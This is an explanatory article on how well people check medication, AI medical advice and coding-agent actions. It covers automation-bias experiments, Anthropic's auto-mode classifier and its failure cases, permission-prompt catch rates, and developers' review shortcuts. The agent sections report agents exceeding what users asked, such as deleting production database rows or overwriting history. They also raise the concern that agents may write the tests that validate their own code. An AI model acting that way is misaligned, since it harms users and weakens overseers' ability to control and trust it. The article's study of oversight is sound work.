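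The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for more than 93% of them, so an auditor who counted signatures would have found high compliance. But only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the doses, were independent. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, which the researchers call priming. For example, a nurse might hold up the syringe and say "that's five millilitres, isn't it?"

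Where the hospital required a double check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error. The estimate is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete check, and the confidence interval runs from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. Those 231 doses may also have differed from the rest, for instance if nurses skipped the check on busy shifts or for medicines they knew well. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether independent checks work.

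Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the hospital did not require it. For those, the odds of an error were 29% lower than for doses that one nurse checked alone, and the errors were potentially less serious. Independent checks were rare here too, at 1.7% according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, so independence cannot explain much of the difference. A nurse who chooses to ask a colleague may have a specific doubt, and so may direct the colleague's attention to the right place. Or the nurses who ask may be more careful and would have made fewer errors anyway. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the nurses decided when to ask.

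*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were made before the double check and could still have been corrected. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the faulty step during the check but did not recognise the error. In the other 15, they apparently did not discuss that step. However, checking is especially hard in an emergency.

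The wider research does not settle whether double checking is worthwhile. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and judged the evidence insufficient, partly because only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses under double checking and 2.98 under single checking. That is one error avoided for about every 1,160 doses, or about 124 hours of checking at the Sydney average of 6.4 minutes per check. The same article warns that double checks can diffuse responsibility, since each nurse may rely on the other to check properly.

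## Experiments in which people check AI advice and drafts

Hospital records rarely show an error that both the first doctor and the reviewer missed. Experimenters can use cases with known answers, or plant errors themselves, then count the errors that reviewers miss. These experiments are less realistic, though, because most of the patients are fictional and nobody is harmed if a reviewer is careless.

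### Google's test of an approval step

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an approval step much like an attending physician's review of a resident's note. The AI system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text chat but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then writes a note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor must approve the message before it is sent.

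The review screen shows the full transcript of the chat on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message but not the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). The human interviewers followed the same rules as g-AMIE and also wrote notes and draft messages. Twenty primary care doctors with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. A separate panel of doctors rated the notes before and after the review.

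The reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, some after edits. They accepted the same share from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% from the early-career doctors. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human interviewers', probably because its notes were wordier.

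Across all three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the notes' sections. But their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), left it unchanged in 43 and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). When an early-career doctor had written the note, the edits improved the diagnoses in 20% of scenarios.

Reviewers did improve g-AMIE's follow-up arrangements, though they tended to worsen its choice of tests. They also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. The transcript probably helped them catch these, because they could compare a symptom in the note with what the patient typed.

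A transcript shows the reviewer what was said in the interview, but it is only a partial record of the patient. The scenarios came with lists of "red flag" symptoms that an interviewer might ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them. Both groups of human interviewers covered fewer, and a good clinician would not need to ask about them all. But if the interviewer didn't ask an important question, the reviewer had no answer to read. When interviewed, some reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient.

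### When the draft is better than the reviewer

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the final result worse by spoiling correct work. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all wrong diagnoses but changes 6% of the right ones to wrong ones. If 40 of 100 draft diagnoses are wrong, the reviewer fixes 20 and spoils about four. If a better drafter gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer fixes five and spoils about five, so the total number of errors stays about the same.

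Something like this may have happened in Google's study. According to an automated rating, g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression towards the mean as another possible explanation, since a note that starts with an unusually high rating has more room to fall than to rise.

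Counting improved and worsened diagnoses also leaves out how much each change matters. If a reviewer removes a reasonable alternative from ten lists of possible diagnoses but sends one patient to hospital in time, the review was probably worthwhile. The study had only 60 scenarios and no planted errors, so it could not have measured this well or shown how often reviewers catch dangerous mistakes.

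The study has other limitations. Its patients were actors working from a script with a known answer, whereas real patients may misremember their symptoms or have two illnesses at once. The reviewers could not examine anyone, had no training in this kind of review and did not know which tests their imaginary clinic could offer. Doctors who know their patients and their clinic might make better edits, but they may also have a queue of cases and less time for each. Google paid for the study. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old, and a newer one would probably leave reviewers even fewer errors to fix.

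A reviewer can also add what the AI left out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built 100 test cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Across the range of AI systems they tested on these cases, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. In a randomised study, 101 attending physicians then wrote plans for such cases with and without AI tools. In one arm they could use GPT-5.4, a strong general-purpose model.

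The AI improved the doctors' plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Including all its suggestions would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the doctors knew useful things that the AI had missed. The scoring program was strict about omissions and often penalised plans that implied a step without stating it, so some of the gap may reflect how doctors write.

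Radiologists have also given AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. Access to the model's output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they put too much weight on their own judgement. At an approval step, such overconfidence would lead to needless edits and rejections. An organisation that rewards reviewers for making changes, as proof that they are paying attention, would encourage the same error.

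### Errors planted in draft messages

A simulation published by Biro and colleagues in 2025 measured how often doctors caught errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

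*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, found that 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor caught them all. Only five dealt with the child's ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least one doctor in five edited the draft but left the mistake in. An auditor who used the change rate as evidence of checking would have wrongly credited these doctors.

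Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The experiment cannot confirm this, since every doctor saw the same share of faulty drafts. It also did not include doctors who answered the messages without drafts, so some might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. But the signs were apparently in the message they were answering, so missing data is unlikely to explain the failure.

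More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, but dangerous drafts may be less common in practice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of simulated cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. If it applies to reading messages, doctors would catch a smaller share of such errors than they did in the simulation.

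In live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent 919 replies. They started from the draft in 58% of cases but kept a substantial part of it in only a quarter of all replies.

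The Dutch clinicians also seem to have read the drafts. Those who kept much of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last opening the message and starting to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then wrote faster, so the total time was almost the same (153 and 157 seconds). Reading and discarding drafts are both signs of attention, but the study can't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a dangerous omission, because nobody planted errors in the drafts. Clinicians may have rewritten them mainly because the tone was wrong or the answer too general.

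Human review can work very well when the reviewer has something to compare the draft with. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of medical notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Anyone who has the recording, or clearly remembers dictating the note, can tell that a word is wrong. The paper also notes that omissions from AI-written summaries are harder to catch.

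### Deliberately wrong advice

The clearest demonstration that doctors follow wrong suggestions predates their common use of language models. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

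In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased model. The advice made the clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of it did not remove this effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether errors in AI advice mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for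 those who received error-free recommendations. They also chose the right leading diagnosis less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the first group's recommendations were sound. If the errors did no harm on the three unaltered cases, the share of correct leading diagnoses was about 29 percentage points lower on the three cases the researchers had altered. Consulting the AI was also voluntary, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

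However, the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap could come from the first group missing out on help rather than being misled. Other experiments have also measured how people perform without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below what the participants achieved without AI.

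*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists adopted an erroneous AI answer, and became less accurate as a result, in only 12 of 5,264 readings. That 0.2% is the risk to an average patient with this AI, and it is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the readings. The pathologists were misled in 10% of those 120, which indicates how they handled the AI's errors. This is still far better than the mammography result. The pathologists had the slides in front of them, and no one had chosen the AI's errors to mislead them.

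Expertise probably explains some of the differences between studies. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small 2026 simulation of breast imaging, found that wrong AI risk estimates misled doctors with more radiology training much less often than those with less. Experience also reduced the effect in the 2023 mammography experiment, but even very experienced readers erred more than half the time when the AI suggestion was wrong.

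### Judging the case before seeing the answer

Experiments give only partial support to the idea that an independent check protects reviewers from a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin disease. Each doctor first recorded an answer alone, then saw an AI's answer with extracts from its sources. The doctor judged whether each extract supported that answer and could then revise the original one.

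Doctors answered first and then saw the AI's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64% of the time. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer. Committing to an answer first did not prevent this, and it is unclear whether it helped at all, because no group saw the AI's answer first.

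Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the source extracts supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the direction of cause is uncertain. The doctors rated the extracts after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support for it.

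Citations let a reviewer read the source, but they don't necessarily satisfy the condition of access to raw data. Here the system chose the extracts and highlighted the relevant sentences, and an extract could be about the right disease without establishing the answer. A reviewer who reads only what the system has selected still relies on the system's presentation of the evidence.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors either to use a customised GPT-4 from the start of each case or to write their own assessment before consulting it. The average scores were 85% when the AI came first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could easily be chance. Both were higher than the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better,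 by about nine percentage points.

That result is weaker evidence against independent checks than it seems. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. When the AI is usually right, a doctor who defers to it will usually do well. The benefit of an independent judgement should appear when the AI is wrong, and this trial wasn't designed to isolate those cases.

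The trial also raised doubts about whether the AI's opinion was independent of the doctor's. Doctors who went first pasted their own assessment into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case by itself before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answers influenced its analysis anyway. A doctor might then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the doctor's own view. To provide a true second opinion, the software would have to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI had finished its analysis.

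Few of these experiments varied the time available. Emely Rosbach and colleagues did so in a web-based study, where 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without time pressure. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With so few participants and a single task, the study can't establish that hurried reviewers defer to AI no more often than unhurried ones. The pathologists also had the evidence on the screen already. Reviewers who have to open a file or search a log for it might skip that step when rushed.

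### Accountability and defensive agreement

In Google's study, the researchers told all the reviewing doctors to act as if they would be responsible for the patient's outcome, so the study can't show whether this instruction made them more careful. In the best-known experiment on that question, from 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias than students who did not expect to answer for anything. They were less likely to overlook events that the aid had failed to report, or to follow a wrong instruction when other instruments contradicted it.

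Two years earlier, the same researchers and a colleague had published a similar experiment with professional pilots. Telling the pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. The instruction may have added little to the responsibility professional pilots already feel. If so, telling an attending physician that they are accountable would not change much either.

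A 2023 radiology experiment suggests that accountability can even increase agreement with incorrect AI results. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three of the sessions, the radiologists saw results from a supposed AI, which missed a problem on four X-rays and raised a false alarm on eight. Before one of these sessions, the researchers said that they would delete the AI's results, and before the other two, that they would keep them on file. In one of those two sessions, the AI also outlined the suspicious area.

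| What the radiologist had | Missed a problem the AI had missed | Ordered a needless scan after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result, to be kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result with outline, to be kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Keeping the result on file raised the rate of needless scans from 80.5% to 86.0%. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about three of 48 readings (six radiologists each read eight false alarms). Seeing a wrong result at all harmed accuracy far more than believing that someone might look it up later. The outline seems to have cancelled the effect of keeping the result on file, perhaps because radiologists who knew where to look could judge the suspicion for themselves.

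Studies of mock jurors help explain why a radiologist might go along with a false alarm. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with half if the AI had missed it too. The gap was smaller in a second version about a missed lung cancer. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a flag therefore leaves evidence for the patient to use, while ordering an unnecessary scan is much less likely to end in court.

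Agreeing with the AI does not always protect a doctor from blame. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, the doctor gained no similar protection by rejecting it and giving standard care. Jurors seem to consider ordinary medical practice as well as the AI's advice. The participants responded individually to short written cases, whereas a real jury hears experts and deliberates. But a doctor's behaviour depends on what the doctor expects a jury to do, and that expectation may be no better informed than the participants' judgments.

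The students and the radiologists were accountable for different things. The students expected to have to justify their performance or accuracy, and the best way to prepare was to check the instruments. The radiologists knew only that the AI's answer would stay on file next to theirs. A disagreement would stand out in that record, while a shared mistake would look reasonable because the AI had supported it.

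Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of accountability research that people think more carefully when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. This works when that person is well informed and cares about accuracy and about how the decision was reached. When people do know the person's view, they tend to adopt it because it is easy to defend. A recorded AI recommendation can have the same effect, particularly if managers question reviewers only when they override it. Reviewers would have more reason to check if they also had to explain some of the cases in which they agreed with the AI.

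## Approving what AI agents do: an experiment and usage records

Coding agents are programs that change software on their own by reading files, editing them and running commands on a developer's computer. Before doing something that could cause damage, an agent can stop and show a permission prompt, which lets the developer approve or refuse that one action. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads and searches files freely but asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The developer can also tell it to stop asking about commands of that kind.

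In most commercial products, the approval prompt shows only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A developer can read that line and still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The developer has to open the script separately to see that code.

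That paper also analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking and so saw no prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, hands most approvals to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic describes the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go through unchecked. For almost everything else, the classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. An attending physician who hears only the resident's presentation lacks this protection. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent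 looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment that helped justify the change.

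Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each tester met one seeded fault, a permission prompt whose text changed partway through the session to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

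The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain this. So could experience, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another, and people miss more of what they rarely see, as the mammography experiment found. The late group may also have contained more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts in a session. Placing the dangerous command at random would help to rule out that last explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

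### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic published the two totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The rest follows by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom right of the table matters most to anyone thinking of using both checks. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but 1,053 people would have had to answer every prompt in their sessions.

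If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would also have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16 commands. They caught only six, which suggests that the testers and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. The gap is too large to be chance if the testers saw many different commands. But if hundreds of testers saw the same few, one or two deceptive commands could explain it. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the testers saw.

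### How far the result carries over

The paid testers weren't protecting their own work, so they lacked a reason to stop that a developer would have if a command were about to delete six months of their code. A tester might even reasonably approve a deletion because they think a test environment is meant to be broken. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

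In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who said "clean up the PR", for example, had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users ought to be good at catching this kind of error because they know what they meant. The testers in the August experiment were working on someone else's project and had much less of this knowledge, so the 5% may understate what an attentive owner would add. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the time, so people doing their own work do catch such errors, although the collection can't show how often.

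Anthropic was also testing its own product, with commands it considered dangerous, and was about to make that product the default. The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so a reader can't tell whether those who blocked the command had spotted the danger or simply refused a lot of prompts. The March article gives one for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. But the developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that real customers depend on.

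Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for "clearly dangerous" commands is so low that these objections would have to be very strong to defend manual approval as it is usually practised. They are better reasons to doubt the exact figure and to think that better results might be possible.

### Experiments with higher catch rates

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these and still allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

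Several differences could explain why this is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. In Yan's experiment, two in five of the actions were out of bounds, the session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The two experiments also tested different kinds of error. Approval rates in Yan's ranged from 21%, for a public post saying that the user was travelling, to 88%, for a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many of those who approved the call had probably read the prompt and liked the idea.

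A second group in Yan's experiment had help from an AI model, which allowed eight of the harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten actions to the person, including all seven that were out of bounds. These participants answered far fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts deserved a refusal, but they blocked only 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, no better than the participants who saw every action. A third group set rules in advance and did worst. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that the assistant asked about. Removing prompts did not by itself make people more careful with the rest, though a session of a few minutes is a poor test of fatigue.

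Access to the raw data seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what the reviewer saw. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name are fine, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows, and the request doesn't show this.

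Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
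| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, from the log to a statement of the action's combined effect, may also have helped, but the estimate is consistent with no benefit. Reviewers with the best version still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. They also took twice as long as those with the short description. At that pace, 100 prompts would take a developer 55 minutes instead of 27, and Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

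### What users approve and reject

Anthropic's usage records show that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (the March article gave 93%). An approval rate alone can't show whether people check what they approve, but the experiment suggests that they mostly don't.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of those active on the command line had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% covers only the commands the agent still had to ask about.

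Developers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and one interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the entire C drive, which holds a Windows computer's main files. Looking harder at such requests should help people catch the sort of command that Anthropic's testers approved, so either the testers were unusual or people overestimate how well they check.

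Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts a task, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more than prompts. That may well be right, since a plan is written in ordinary language and developers see it when they are already thinking about the task.

But the two decisions differ in other ways. Plans probably contain more to object to than single commands do, since a plan can be too ambitious, too vague or not what the developer had in mind. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a second draft, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. People who ask for plans may also be more careful already. The 39% also doesn't measure how many bad plans get through. Nobody seems to have planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted who noticed, though a designer choosing between approval of plans and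 approval of actions would most want that result.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

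Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work, but the comparison is weaker in every other respect. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, and the people who chose it may have had different skills or given the agent different tasks. For example, a developer about to change a production database might switch to manual approval. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if manual approval were the better safeguard.

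The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose serious harm occurred in one of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, but the systems flagged 16 manual sessions and 42 auto mode sessions per 10,000. Serious harm would then account for 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe. To show whether one mode is safer, Anthropic would have to report harm as a share of all sessions or randomly assign users to a mode.

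In manual sessions, standing rules may have let some of the harmful commands through without anyone seeing them. Auto mode doesn't apply the broadest of these rules. The comparison therefore reflects manual approval as people have configured it, and is only weak evidence of what happens when someone reads each request.

### How developers supervise agents in practice

Approval prompts are only one part of how developers keep control of agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete. They work out a plan with the agent, often over several drafts, which fits the idea that developers who reject a plan are often asking for a revision. They can watch the agent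 as it works, but rarely do. They do most of their checking at the end, when they review the finished code.

The developers had so much work to check that they had adopted four shortcuts for that final review. They read the agent's plan instead of checking what it did. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the agent may have written the tests. They skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd. They trusted the agent when the work was in an area they didn't know well. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

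The shortcuts can miss an error in different ways. The plan and the summary can omit it, and a reviewer who doesn't know the language may see it without recognising it. Relying on the plan is especially awkward given the 39% rejection rate, because scrutinising a plan carefully protects the developer only if the agent then follows it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair for prototypes, where several of the developers cared little about the code. It is less reassuring for software that other people depend on, and at least one developer still read and approved every line of such code. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at one large technology company, and the interviews don't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The agents of mid-2025 also handled much smaller tasks than today's agents do. Developers who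 now leave an agent running for hours presumably have more to review and have seen less of the work happen.

### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", for reasons more basic than tiredness. Users of an agent have to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent, using information that arrives faster than anyone can read it. They start approving by habit, and their skills fade from disuse, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

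Approvals can also create a feedback loop, because developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, skimmable summaries, which would make real checking even harder.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about habit, but it happened within single sessions, so it can't show a loss of skill over months. The third of practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they had grown less careful may be losing skill, or they may have learned that the agent seldom errs. If they have learned that, checking less is partly reasonable. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and give no case in which training has produced it.

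They do answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first argument is stronger than the second, since the changes might also make agents easier to supervise.

Anthropic's remedy for the same approval fatigue is to take most of the decisions away from the user, while Mitchell and colleagues want agents and workplaces that help people stay alert and keep their skills. The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and saving human attention for decisions that need judgement. They differ on what happens to that judgement when people seldom use it.

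### Twice the code and thinner review

If a classifier handles the prompts, the main human check left is the review of finished code. A developer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague normally approves it before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

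The company reached its goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, roughly nine times as many went through with no human review. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved twice as many as before.

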